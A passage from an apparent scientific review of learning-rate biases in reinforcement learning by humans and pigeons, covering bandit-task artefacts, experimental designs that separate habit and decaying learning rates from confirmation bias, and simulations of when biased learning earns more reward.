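Another way to look for change is to fit constant learning rates to successive stretches of a long experiment. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dynamics Learning Rate Bias in Pigeons*, using ten overlapping windows of 200 trials each. Five pigeons pecked one of two keys for food. One key gave food 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The rate for bad surprises was larger than the rate for good ones at first, but smaller towards the end, when the birds chose the better key about 95 per cent of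 the time.

The early part of this result is doubtful because the model started both values at 0. The researchers describe this as an equal expectation of winning and not winning, but with outcomes of 1 and 0 it is an expectation of never winning, and a start that is too low can shift fitted rates towards a negativity bias. The late part is more useful. After hundreds of trials, a learning rate of 1/(t + 3) would hardly change within a window, so slowing down could do little to distort the fit of a constant-rate model, yet the positivity bias was largest then. A habit of repeating the same choice could explain it instead, because the model had no term for repetition and the birds had almost stopped choosing the other key.

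Learning that slows down can, in principle, be distinguished from learning with unequal rates. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm that infers the update rule from data instead of assuming one. In simulations, it recovered the correct rule for learners with a constant rate, a rate that decayed over time, or unequal rates for good and bad surprises. However, the 100 learners in each simulation all had the same parameters, unlike real participants.

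### The reply to Godara

The most direct answer comes from a preprint, *Genuine Learning Biases Persist After Accounting for Temporally Decreasing Learning Rates*. It re-analyses six datasets, comparing models with learning biases to models whose learning rates follow from Bayes' rule or decay in some other way. The models with biases fitted better throughout. The bias also persisted in models that included decay, a combination Godara had suggested but not fitted. The preprint concludes that falling learning rates can't account for the asymmetries.

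This result fits the calculation above, in which the Bayesian model's lead disappears once one set of parameters has to explain a person's whole session. It is also good evidence against the strong claim that people are unbiased learners who merely slow down. It is weaker evidence against Godara's claim about human data, that accounting for decay should reduce the bias. A bias can persist and still be smaller than the published estimates, as happened when Palminteri added a gradual habit to the model in 2023.

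In March 2026, Godara (2026) answered a critique by Cecchi and Palminteri in *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri*, arguing that models should let learning rates change over time. The two sides are therefore still arguing about what a standard model should contain.

Habit can produce a similar artefact, for which Godara cites Katahira's 2018 simulations of repeated choice. Falling learning rates, habits and unequal learning rates all make people switch less often, so a model that includes only two of them can attribute the effect of the third to the others. Vidal-Perez and colleagues' test compares the measured bias with what a habit alone would produce, but all of its simulated learners have a constant learning rate. An experiment can therefore pass the test because its participants had a habit and also learned more slowly over time, even if none of them favoured confirming outcomes.

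## Which experimental designs can tell the explanations apart

Habits and learning rates that fall over time both distort fitted learning rates, so researchers have also looked for signs of bias in the raw choices. These signs are useful only if people without the bias would behave differently. Palminteri and Lebreton proposed three such signs in 2022: a strong preference between two equally good options, slow adaptation after a reversal, and a preference for a risky option over a safe one with the same average payout.

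Vidal-Perez and colleagues checked these signs by simulating two kinds of learner, one with unequal learning rates and no habit, and one with equal learning rates and a habit of repeating choices. They ran 50,000 simulations of a single 24-trial block for every strength of bias or habit.

### Equal options, reversals and risky choices

When both options won half the time, both simulated learners settled on one option. A strong preference between equal options therefore can't show which kind of learner a person is.

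In the simulated reversal task, option A won 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and the two swapped after trial 12. Both learners were slow to change. The habit's effect can be calculated from the average values that Vidal-Perez and colleagues fitted to the 2017 complete-feedback data (β = 1.79, τ = 0.38, φ = 2.43). With outcomes coded +1 and −1, B's true value after the swap is 1.2 higher than A's, which adds 2.15 in favour of B to the exponent in the softmax rule. After a long run of choosing A, the habit adds 2.43 in favour of A. Therefore, even a learner whose estimates had fully caught up with the swap would still choose A 57 per cent of the time. After one choice of B, the habit would weaken enough for the learner to choose B again 83 per cent of the time.

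The risk task looks more promising. A safe option always pays 0, and a risky one pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. A learner who learns more from wins than from losses overvalues the risky option, whereas in the simulations a habit shifted choices towards the safe option. A preference for the risky option would therefore count against habit as the explanation.

Under partial feedback, a positivity bias produces a preference for the risky option only when the bias is large. A learner who loses on the risky option tends to switch to the safe one, and then sees no further outcomes that could correct the low estimate of the risky option. This makes even an unbiased learner prefer the safe option, and a positivity bias has to outweigh that effect.

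The long-run share of risky choices follows from how long the learner waits between plays. If the risky option's value after a play is V, the softmax rule gives a chance of 1/(1 + exp(−βV)) of choosing it on each later trial, so the average wait until the next play is 1 + exp(−βV) trials. The share of risky choices is therefore

1 / (1 + average of exp(−βV))

where the average is over plays of the risky option. The table gives the approximate result for learners with an average learning rate of 0.4 and β = 2.21, the values in the simulations.

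| αc+ | αc− | Long-run share of risky choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 42% |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 58% |

Across the ten published experiments, Vidal-Perez and colleagues estimate that the learning rates differ by about 0.1 on average. A person with that bias would still prefer the safe option. A habit would strengthen this preference and could hide a real bias completely. Even a preference for the risky option is ambiguous, because some people like risk.

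### Regression on the last two outcomes

Katahira proposed a different indicator in 2018. The researcher takes every trial that follows two consecutive choices of the same option, and uses the outcomes of those choices to predict whether the person will choose that option again. The indicator is the interaction between the two outcomes, that is, whether the effect of the older outcome depends on the newer one.

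Suppose a learner values an option at 0.5 and has a learning rate of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses. An initial win raises the value to 0.65 and an initial loss lowers it to 0.45, a difference of 0.20. If the second outcome is a win, the learner keeps 70 per cent of the old estimate, so the difference shrinks to 0.14. If it is a loss, the learner keeps 90 per cent and the difference is 0.18. The first outcome matters less when the second is a win, so the interaction between the two outcomes is negative. With a single learning rate of 0.2, the difference is 0.16 in both cases, so there is no interaction.

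Katahira validated the negative interaction as a sign of bias in one design, with 200 trials, reward probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, and three reversals, and only for learners who tended to repeat their choices. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that learners who tended to alternate also produced a negative interaction in that design. These learners could make a whole group's interaction negative even when the group repeated choices on average. In an ordinary task with stable probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent, every strength of habit the researchers tried, including zero, produced a negative interaction, so even an unbiased learner with no habit seems to show the sign there.

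This is likely because the regression includes only two outcomes, while the choice also depends on everything the learner found out earlier. For example, two wins in a row are much more common for the better option, which the learner already has other reasons to choose again.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* proposes a newer measure that also needs no fitted learning rates. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether a person will stay or switch that disappears once we know the last trial was a loss. In simulations with reward probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, its value over the first ten trials of each block fell as the positivity bias grew (a correlation of −0.93).

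*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* did not test the sign on learners with a habit, and a small example suggests that the sign would not distinguish a habit from a bias. In the earlier example of a mild habit, the even learner with the habit and the learner with rates of 0.4 and 0 behaved identically after one trial, repeating their choice after 73 per cent of wins and 50 per cent of losses. If half the outcomes are wins, the measure is −0.02 for both, compared with +0.02 for an even learner without a habit. This is a narrow test because it covers only one trial.

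### Four options with two averages and two spreads

A habit and a learning bias both make people repeat choices, so these signs cannot distinguish them. Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task in which the important choices are between options that people have chosen about equally often, so a habit should not favour either one.

The task has four options whose payouts follow bell curves. Two options are good, with an average payout of 2, and two are poor, with an average of 1. One good option and one poor option have a wide spread (a standard deviation of 1), and the other two have a narrow spread (0.5). In the learning phase, participants choose 50 times between the good wide option and the poor narrow one, and 50 times between the good narrow option and the poor wide one. They see the outcomes of both options on every trial. In the test phase, they choose 50 times between the two good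 options and 50 times between the two poor ones, without feedback, so they can't learn anything new.

During the learning phase, people mostly choose the good options and reject the poor ones. A person with a confirmation bias learns more from unusually high payouts of a chosen option and from unusually low payouts of a rejected one. The wide options have more extreme payouts, so the bias distorts their values more. The estimate for an option that the person always chooses stops drifting at the value Q* for which

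αc+ × average of max(R − Q*, 0) = αc− × average of max(Q* − R, 0)

If rewards follow a bell curve, Q* is their true average plus k times their standard deviation, where k depends only on the ratio of the two learning rates. If αc+ is three times αc−, k is about 0.44. For an option the person always rejects, a confirmation bias of the same strength makes k about −0.44. The next table compares three learners who always choose the good options during the learning phase.

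| Option | Equal rates | Confirmation bias | Valence bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, wide | 2.00 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Good, narrow | 2.00 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Poor, wide | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.44 |
| Poor, narrow | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.22 |

In the test phase, the learner with a confirmation bias prefers the wide option of the good pair and the narrow option of the poor pair. The learner with a valence bias prefers the wide option in both pairs, as does someone who simply likes risk. The learner with equal learning rates has no preference on average.

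The way the learning phase pairs the options prevents a habit from producing the crossed pattern. Each pair contains one wide and one narrow option, so the two pairs are equally noisy and people choose the two good options about equally often. Habit therefore favors neither good option when the two meet in the test phase, and the same is true of the two poor options. In simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, learners with equal learning rates had no average preference, whatever the strength of their habit.

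Falling learning rates should not produce the pattern either, as long as they are equal for good and bad surprises. A Bayesian learner who knew that wide options are less reliable would rely a little more on prior expectations for them. If those expectations lay between the two averages, the learner would slightly undervalue the good wide option and overvalue the poor wide one, the opposite of what a confirmation bias predicts.

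The main practical problem is that the effect is small. In the published experiments, the estimated learning rates differ by about 0.1. If they are 0.45 and 0.35, k is only 0.10, the values of the two good options differ by 0.05, and a learner with β = 2.21 chooses the wide one about 53 per cent of the time. The last few outcomes before the test phase typically shift the two estimates by about 0.56 relative to each other, more than ten times the 0.05 difference. Because the test phase gives no feedback, all 50 choices between a pair depend on the same noisy difference.

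By a rough calculation, an experiment with one such block per person would need between 500 and 1,000 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the crossed pattern. If the bias were twice as large, it would need about a quarter as many. Running several blocks with new symbols would also help, because the noise would differ between blocks. A longer learning phase would not help much if people's learning rates stay constant, because their estimates would keep changing with the latest outcomes.

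### A similar experiment with another explanation

In the 2026 revision of their preprint, Vidal-Perez and colleagues still present the four-option task as a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it. The closest existing experiment is in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* (Moeller, Grohn and colleagues, 2021). It also crossed two averages with two spreads, using payouts of 1 to 99 points, averages of 60 and 40, and standard deviations of 20 and 5. The 27 participants each did four blocks of 120 trials, but they saw only the outcome of the option they chose, and all possible pairs appeared throughout, so there was no separate test phase.

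Participants showed the crossed pattern, preferring the wide option when both options were good (P = 0.034) and the narrow one when both were poor (P = 0.032). They chose the wide option about 12 percentage points more often when both options were good than when both were poor (P = 0.0016), and the preferences developed gradually as they learned.

Moeller and colleagues had predicted this result from a theory of dopamine that does not need unequal learning rates. When a good pair appears on the screen, it is better than the average pair, which is a good surprise. The surprise briefly raises dopamine, which makes people give more weight to the upper end of each option's payouts. A poor pair has the opposite effect. In their model, the attractiveness of an option is

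Q + tanh(ωδ) × S

Here Q is the option's learned average, S is its learned spread, and δ is the surprise when the pair appears, calculated as the average value of the two options shown minus the average value of all four. The constant ω sets the strength of the effect, and tanh keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1. Once people have learned the averages, δ is about +10 for a good pair and −10 for a poor one, so a larger spread makes an option more attractive in good pairs and less attractive in poor ones.

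A model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises had a marginally better BIC than the dopamine model, but in simulations it reproduced the preference in only one of the two situations. This does not rule out a confirmation bias in the task that Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose, because under partial feedback the learning-rate model could not include learning from rejected options. But the dopamine model also predicts the crossed pattern in that task, since good and poor pairs appear in that task's test phase too. Vidal-Perez and colleagues expect any preference in the test phase to be unique evidence of unequal learning rates, and this experiment makes that doubtful.

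Researchers could separate the two explanations by having a computer make the choices in the learning phase for some participants. If the crossed pattern comes from a confirmation bias that depends on choosing freely, it should then disappear. If it comes from surprise at the pair on the screen, it should remain, because those participants would still learn the averages and spreads.

### Offering a new option

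Godara proposes a test to distinguish a confirmation bias from falling learning rates. Both reduce switching, but when two options each win half the time, the estimates of a Bayesian learner, whose learning rates fall, approach 0.5, while a confirmation bias makes them diverge. The test adds a third option, whose win probability lies between the two models' predicted values for one of the original options. Participants learn about the new option separately and then choose between it and the original.

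A biased learner with β = 5 and learning rates of 0.3 for confirming and 0.1 for disconfirming outcomes values A at about 0.65 and B at about 0.35 once it has come to favour A. After 24 trials, a Bayesian learner values its favourite at about 0.55 on average and the other option at about 0.45. If each learner's favourite is then paired with a new option that wins 60 per cent of the time, and participants learn this rate accurately, the biased learner should prefer its favourite and the Bayesian learner should prefer the new option. At β = 5, each would choose its preferred option only 56 per cent of the time, so a researcher would need many choices or many participants to tell them apart.

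How participants learn about the new option also matters, because a biased learner who chooses it repeatedly will overvalue it too. With learning rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the estimated value of an option that wins 60 per cent of the time settles at 0.82, well above A, so the biased learner would choose the new option, as the Bayesian learner does. Participants could instead learn about it through forced choices, which seem to produce less bias, or the experimenter could tell them its odds.

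Habit could also affect the result, because participants have often chosen A but never freely chosen the new option. A learner with equal rates, an estimate of 0.55 for A, and a habit of φ = 1 would choose A about 68 per cent of the time, and so would look biased. Offering the new option against B, which participants usually rejected, would avoid most of this problem. If the new option won 40 per cent of the time, a learner with a confirmation bias would prefer it to B, while an unbiased learner would prefer B, with or without a habit.

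A better design would offer several new options with different odds. The odds at which a participant is indifferent between a new option and an old one would give a direct estimate of the old option's value. Godara plots predictions of this kind but collected no data, and no published experiment seems to have used the test.

### Designs and the explanations they exclude

The table compares six designs. "Yes" means that the explanation in that column can't, by itself, produce the result that a confirmation bias predicts for that design.

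| Design | Valence bias | Perseveration | Falling learning rates | Risk preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial feedback | No | No | No | Yes |
| Complete feedback, independent outcomes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Forced choices | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reversal | Only with complete feedback | No | No | Yes |
| Four-option task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it is the same for good and poor pairs |
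| New-option test | Only if tested against both old options | Only if tested against the rejected option | Yes | Yes |

The "Yes" answers for risk preference in the first four rows and the last row assume that every option pays one of the same two amounts. Risk preference can then change how good a win feels compared with a loss, but one option can still be more attractive than another only because it wins more often. This no longer holds if the task includes a safe option or different amounts.

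For the reversal design, complete feedback matters because a valence bias raises the value of both options. In the earlier reversal example, a learner with a valence bias and rates of 0.3 and 0.1 would take about three trials to stop favouring the old option, no more than a learner with equal rates and far fewer than one with a confirmation bias. The valence learner keeps up because it learns quickly from the wins of the option it had been rejecting, which it would not see under partial feedback.

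Forced choices can rule out a valence bias, since a win is good news whoever made the choice. They can't isolate a confirmation bias, though, because they don't rule out perseveration. People may form habits only from their own decisions, as the task-switching experiments described earlier suggest. Vidal-Perez and colleagues build this possibility into their model of the forced-choice experiments, in which a forced choice weakens the habit for both symbols instead of strengthening it for the one the computer picked.

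Learning rates that fall over time could produce the same difference between free and forced trials. They make a person hold on to an early preference, which would look like a bias on free trials and roughly cancel out on forced ones, as a bias towards existing opinions would.

Two changes would make forced choices more informative. First, researchers could analyse forced trials separately for the person's favourite symbol and the other symbol, which would also test for falling learning rates. Falling rates predict more learning from wins for the favourite and more from losses for the other symbol, while a bias that depends on choosing predicts equal learning from wins and losses for both. Second, they could include some free and forced choices without feedback. People learn nothing about payouts from these trials, so if they were later more likely to repeat a free choice than a forced one,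 the difference would have to come from the choice itself.

### Planning an experiment

Adding trials is not a realistic way to remove false bias, because even fits without priors need thousands of trials per person. Adding participants makes the problem worse, because averaging over more people estimates the biased value more precisely. A false bias too small to detect in 20 people can be highly significant in 1,000. Larger samples help only if the design or analysis accounts for the false bias.

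Researchers should therefore simulate each rival explanation before they collect data, using the planned number of trials and the planned analysis. The simulations should include people who alternate between options as well as people who repeat their choices. Katahira's regression passed its original test partly because the test left out people who alternate, and the measure based on information theory has not been tested on learners with any habit. Simulation would also have shown that the risk task needs an unusually large bias, and it gives the sample size that the four-option task would require.

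The fits should not use priors that pull the habit parameter φ towards zero, even in the test against simulated even learners described earlier. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that with such priors, the test wrongly indicated biases in learners who had none. The priors make the estimated habits too weak, so the simulated learners repeat their choices too little and show too small a false bias. The real participants' false bias then looks larger than a habit could explain.

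A published report should give the measured bias alongside the range of group averages that simulated learners without a bias would produce in the same task. Readers could then see how much of the measured bias exceeds the expected error. Vidal-Perez and colleagues note that their method can be adapted to other estimates with systematic errors. For example, adding a falling learning rate to the simulated learners would test a bias against both main alternative explanations at once, using existing data.

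## When unequal learning rates earn more reward

Researchers call unequal learning rates in bandit tasks a bias, but participants earn money for choosing well, not for estimating accurately. A learner who misjudges the value of both options can still pick the better one more often than a learner who judges them correctly. Several research groups have used simulations to find which learning rates earn the most reward.

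### Rich and poor pairs

Cazé and van der Meer (2010), in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, compared three simulated learners: one that learned more from good outcomes, one that learned more from bad outcomes, and one that learned equally from both. The first did best when the two options won 10 and 20 per cent of the time, and the second did best when they won 80 and 90 per cent of the time. The result held for softmax and for a simpler rule that usually picks the higher-valued option but sometimes chooses at random. Cazé and van der Meer published the full analysis, for tasks with partial feedback, in 2013.

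The values at which the two options settle explain the result. In the next table, "positivity" means αc+ is three times αc−, and "negativity" means the reverse.

| Learner | 10% option | 20% option | Gap | 80% option | 90% option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Positivity | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Negativity | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

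With β = 5, the chance of choosing the better option is 55 per cent for a gap of 0.04, 62 per cent for 0.10 and 71 per cent for 0.18. Inflating two low estimates widens the gap between them, but inflating two high ones narrows it because estimates can't go above 1. The gap is widest when the two estimates are centred on 0.5. For the poor pair, this takes a learning-rate ratio of 6, which gives estimates of 0.4 and 0.6.

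By this reasoning, a learner needs no bias for a 75/25 pair, because the true values are already centred on 0.5. However, settling values describe a learner who has tried both options many times. Under partial feedback, as Lefebvre and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper, the learner rarely chooses the poorer option, so its value stays near the starting point. Suppose a learner starts both options at 0.5, tries the poorer one once, loses, and then stays with the better one. With both rates at 0.2, the gap between the learned values approaches 0.35 (0.75 against 0.40). With rates of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses, it approaches 0.45 (0.90 against 0.45). A positivity bias can therefore help in pairs where, judging by the settling values, it would hurt.

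People do not seem to adjust their bias in the way that would be best under this theory. Chambon's group found a positivity bias even in their rich pair (90 and 60 per cent). For that pair, tripling the odds of both options would halve the gap between their settling values, from 0.30 to 0.15.

### Learning from both outcomes

With complete feedback, the best pattern of learning rates no longer depends on whether the options are rich or poor. A confirmation bias raises the estimated value of the chosen option and lowers that of the rejected one, so the two estimates don't converge at either end of the scale. If a learner with a learning-rate ratio of 3 always chooses the better option, the gap between the estimates settles at 0.39 in both the 10/20 and the 80/90 pair, about four times the true difference.

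Lefebvre and colleagues tested how widely this helps. Their simulated learners played between 4 and 1,024 trials and saw the outcomes of both options on each one. The options had every combination of two different win probabilities from 5 to 95 per cent, in steps of ten points. These probabilities either stayed fixed, swapped once, swapped three times or drifted. The researchers tried 361 combinations of a confirming and a disconfirming learning rate, each from 0.05 to 0.95, and compared the rewards with those earned using the best single rate.

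When choices were noisy, learners with a confirmation bias earned more than the best learner with equal rates in all four environments. The advantage appeared in all but the shortest runs and grew with the number of trials. It was largest at moderate levels of noise and disappeared as choices became nearly random, because learned values then had little effect on choices. When learners always chose the option with the higher learned value, some biased combinations did about as well as the best equal rate in these averages, but none did significantly better.

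In one example, three learners faced a 65/35 pair for 128 trials, with β = 10. The learner with equal rates of 0.25 valued the better option correctly, at about 0.65. The learner with rates of 0.35 and 0.15 valued it at about 0.8 and undervalued the poorer one, yet it chose the better option more often. This is because random noise in choice is less likely to reverse a preference when the two values are far apart. The third learner, with rates of 0.45 and 0.05, did worse on average because in some runs it came to value the poorer option more highly.

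Lefebvre and colleagues also simulated the 2017 complete-feedback experiment, using each participant's fitted level of noise. Most participants' fitted learning rates were close to the combinations that earned the most reward. This support is weaker than it seems, because the fits did not account for habits or learning rates that fall over time, either of which can make people look more biased than they are.

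*The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* points out that, besides earning more reward, the bias makes people too optimistic about being right and about what they will earn. This optimism does no harm while they choose only between the same two options. But someone who values an option at 0.9 when it wins 75 per cent of the time would turn down a new one that wins 80 per cent of the time, even if they knew its exact odds.

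### How strong a bias can be

A learner with a strong confirmation bias can get stuck on the wrong option. Suppose the learner always follows its estimates and currently prefers the poorer option. If the confirming rate is b times the disconfirming one, the poorer option settles at b times its true odds of winning, and the rejected better option settles at its true odds divided by b. The mistaken preference therefore sustains itself when b is greater than

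b(crit) = √[(odds of the better option) / (odds of the poorer option)]

Lefebvre and colleagues derived this threshold, which is easier for a learner to exceed when the options are similar.

| Win probabilities | Critical ratio of confirming to disconfirming rate |
|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 1.2 |
| 20% and 10% | 1.5 |
| 65% and 35% | 1.9 |
| 75% and 25% | 3.0 |
| 83% and 17% | 4.9 |

Below the critical ratio, a learner that starts with the wrong preference eventually drops it, whereas above that ratio only an unusual run of outcomes will change its preference. Noisy choices raise the critical ratio because the learner keeps going back to the option it has rejected, and a win there counts as confirming. For a 60/40 pair, the critical ratio is 1.5, and it rises to about 1.7 if the learner picks the lower-valued option on one trial in ten.

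This is probably why the most rewarding bias grows as choices get noisier. Over 1,024 trials with fixed probabilities, the best disconfirming rate was always 0.05. The best confirming rate was 0.10 for learners who always followed their estimates, and 0.15, 0.30 and 0.35 at inverse temperatures of 10, 5 and 3.3. The best ratio of confirming to disconfirming rates rose from 2 to 7.

Even a bias strong enough to lower accuracy may earn more reward when time is limited. Lefebvre and colleagues simulated a learner who gathers evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold, and does so faster when the two values are further apart. A confirmation bias sped up both correct and incorrect choices, so the learner completed more trials in the same time. Some of the more extreme biases therefore earned more per second than equal learning rates, though they earned less per trial. Lefebvre and colleagues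 caution that this may depend on wins adding more reward than errors took away, as they did in the simulation.

A learner who ignores disconfirming outcomes has an infinite ratio, which is above every threshold in the table. Tarantola, Folke and colleagues (2021), in *Confirmation bias optimizes reward learning*, reached a similar conclusion from several million simulated experiments. A confirmation bias counteracted noise and earned more than several alternatives, but only if learners did not completely ignore disconfirming feedback. In their own experiment, people learned more from confirming outcomes but looked most often at outcomes where the rejected option would have paid. This attention slightly weakened the bias, and the researchers suggest that it may keep people from ignoring disconfirming outcomes entirely.

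In *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning*, Bhui proposes a separate benefit. Interpreting an ambiguous outcome in line with existing beliefs, much as a statistician fills in missing data with a best guess, may speed up learning. Most bandit tasks don't test this, because their wins and losses are unambiguous.

### Populations that evolve

In the simulations so far, the researchers fixed the level of noise. Hoxha and colleagues instead let learning rates, inverse temperature and habit evolve together. They published the study in PNAS in September 2025, but the figures here come from their October 2024 preprint.

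Each population had 1,000 learners, who completed 160 trials and saw only the outcomes of their own choices. In each of 200 generations, the 50 learners who chose the better option least often were removed, and the 50 who chose it most often each left two copies. In most of the simulations, learners started with random parameters, so selection only had to remove poor combinations. The table shows the populations' final parameters (a positive φ means a tendency to repeat choices, and a negative φ means a tendency to alternate).

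| Environment | Runs ending with positivity bias | Average αc+ − αc− | Runs ending with φ above 0 | Average φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 100% | 0.18 | 84% | 3.97 |
| 75/25 | 100% | 0.21 | 52% | −0.49 |
| 55/45 | 100% | 0.08 | 0% | −4.29 |
| Poor, 55/5 | 100% | 0.52 | 52% | −0.38 |
| Rich, 95/45 | 36% | −0.03 | 80% | 1.27 |
| 75/25, long blocks (80 trials) | 100% | 0.15 | 100% | 3.64 |
| 75/25, short blocks (5 trials) | 100% | 0.40 | 36% | −1.47 |
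| One reversal, fixed time | 100% | 0.22 | 0% | −3.39 |
| Seven reversals, fixed times | 96% | 0.17 | 0% | −17.02 |
| 31 reversals, fixed times | 0% | −0.29 | 0% | −15.29 |

A positivity bias evolved in every stable environment except the rich one, where Cazé and van der Meer's analysis also favours learning more from bad outcomes. The positivity bias also evolved when reversals were occasional, but a negativity bias replaced it when there were 31 reversals in 160 trials. When reversals are that frequent, a loss often means that the odds have just swapped, so reacting quickly earns more reward.

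Habit evolved much less consistently. It helped in easy tasks and long blocks, where a learner usually finds the better option early and then only has to ignore occasional losses. Reversals always favoured alternating, partly because a learner can build up an urge to switch that coincides with a regular reversal, but alternation also evolved when reversals came at random times. People in the 2017 experiments nevertheless seemed to repeat their choices, although these simulations showed little benefit from doing so.

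The exact sizes are uncertain, partly because the preprint gives two average biases, 0.21 and 0.27, for the same 75/25 environment with 20-trial blocks. Every percentage is also a multiple of four, which would be unlikely with the stated 100 runs and suggests there were 25. The direction of the results is clearer than their size. The lower average, 0.21, is about twice the average difference that Vidal-Perez and colleagues estimate in people.

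Selection also depended only on rank, so a bias could spread even if it earned very little extra reward. In the initial tests, all the populations reached about 80 per cent accuracy, whatever their starting parameters.

### Learning in groups

People often see what happens to others who choose differently, which gives them some of the information that complete feedback provides. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) simulated groups of up to 20 learners who saw one another's choices and outcomes. A learner who had chosen A treated both a win from A and another member's loss from B as confirming. Biased learners had a learning rate of 0.15 for confirming outcomes and 0.05 for disconfirming ones, while unbiased learners had a rate of 0.10 for both.

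Biased groups earned more than unbiased ones in most conditions, and larger groups gained more from the bias. The exceptions were groups of fewer than four in a rich environment (90/70) and single learners in a mixed one (60/40). The problem for a single learner in the rich environment is again that both values rise towards the ceiling, because it gets only partial feedback. In larger groups, someone is usually trying the other option, and the losses from that option keep its value down.

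The best ratio of confirming to disconfirming learning rates was between 2 and 3 in the rich and mixed environments. After 1,000 trials in the rich environment, members of five-person groups had an average chance of choosing the better option of 84 per cent with equal rates, 95 per cent with a ratio of 3 and 87 per cent with a ratio of 9. In pairs, the average chance was 85 per cent with equal rates and 69 per cent with a ratio of 9. In a poor environment (30/10), stronger biases kept helping until the benefit levelled off.

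When biases were strong, pairs also split. One learner came to prefer the better option, while the other learned much less about which was better or even preferred the worse one. This happened because each gave little weight to the other's wins. Learners in groups of five usually agreed. The split disappeared when choices were noisier, but small biased groups in the rich environment still earned less than unbiased ones.

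### A rate that falls instead

Nearly all these studies compare biased learners with unbiased learners that have one constant rate, but an unbiased learner can do better than that. When the odds are fixed, a rate that falls with experience also reduces unnecessary switching without any bias, as Godara showed.

Lefebvre and colleagues tested a learning rate that fell as 1/t, over 1,024 trials with fixed odds and complete feedback. Learners with this rate earned about 0.2 per cent more than those with the best confirmation bias when both always followed their estimates. When choices were noisy, the biased learners earned more, and their lead grew with the noise, from 1.6 per cent at β = 10 to 4.6 per cent at β = 5 and 5.5 per cent at β = 3.3.

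A confirmation bias can earn more reward because it exaggerates the gap between the options' estimated values. In a 65/35 pair the true gap is 0.30, and at β = 5 a learner who knows it exactly picks the better option only 82 per cent of the time. A learner with a confirmation bias of 3 to 1, once it prefers the better option, has an estimated gap of about 0.67 and picks that option about 97 per cent of the time. But an unbiased learner with β = 11 would do just as well. The bias makes up for noise in the learner's choices, so its value depends on whether people can reduce that noise by choosing more strictly.

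There is some evidence that people's choices are noisy, since participants choose inconsistently even when they see both outcomes and have no need to explore. But Lefebvre and colleagues note that the study reporting this, by Findling and colleagues (2019), traced the noise to how participants update values rather than how they choose. Lefebvre and colleagues expect a confirmation bias to help little against such noise, because the noise doesn't consistently narrow or widen the gap between the options' values.

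The comparison with a falling learning rate also applies only when the odds are fixed. If the odds change, a 1/t rate is a poor comparison. An unbiased learner that raised its rate again after a change would be a fairer one, but neither Lefebvre and colleagues nor Hoxha and colleagues included one. Hoxha's populations were limited to constant rates, so the study can't show whether a positivity bias would still evolve if a falling rate were available.

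### Why biased people did worse after reversals

In the 2017 experiments, the more biased participants did no better than the others when the odds were stable, and did worse after a reversal. These results do not necessarily contradict simulations in which a bias earns more reward even when the odds swap once. The simulated advantage is an average over many pairs of odds and over runs of up to 1,024 trials, whereas participants saw the reversing pair for 24 trials, half of them after the swap. A gain of a few per cent, which shrinks in shorter runs, would also be too small to detect with ten more biased and ten less biased participants per experiment.

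The strength of the bias also matters. In the complete-feedback experiment, the more biased half had an average index of 0.72 and the less biased half 0.36, which correspond to learning-rate ratios of about 6 and 2. The critical ratio for the reversing pair is 4.9. A learner that always chose the option it estimated to be better would therefore tend to stay indefinitely with the option it preferred before the reversal if its ratio were 6, but would eventually switch if its ratio were 2. Twelve trials are too few to show this difference fully, and noisy choices would help the more biased learner switch. If habit inflated the fitted rates, the true ratios were lower. Still, the less biased half was close to the range that worked best in Bergerot's groups, and the more biased half was well above it.
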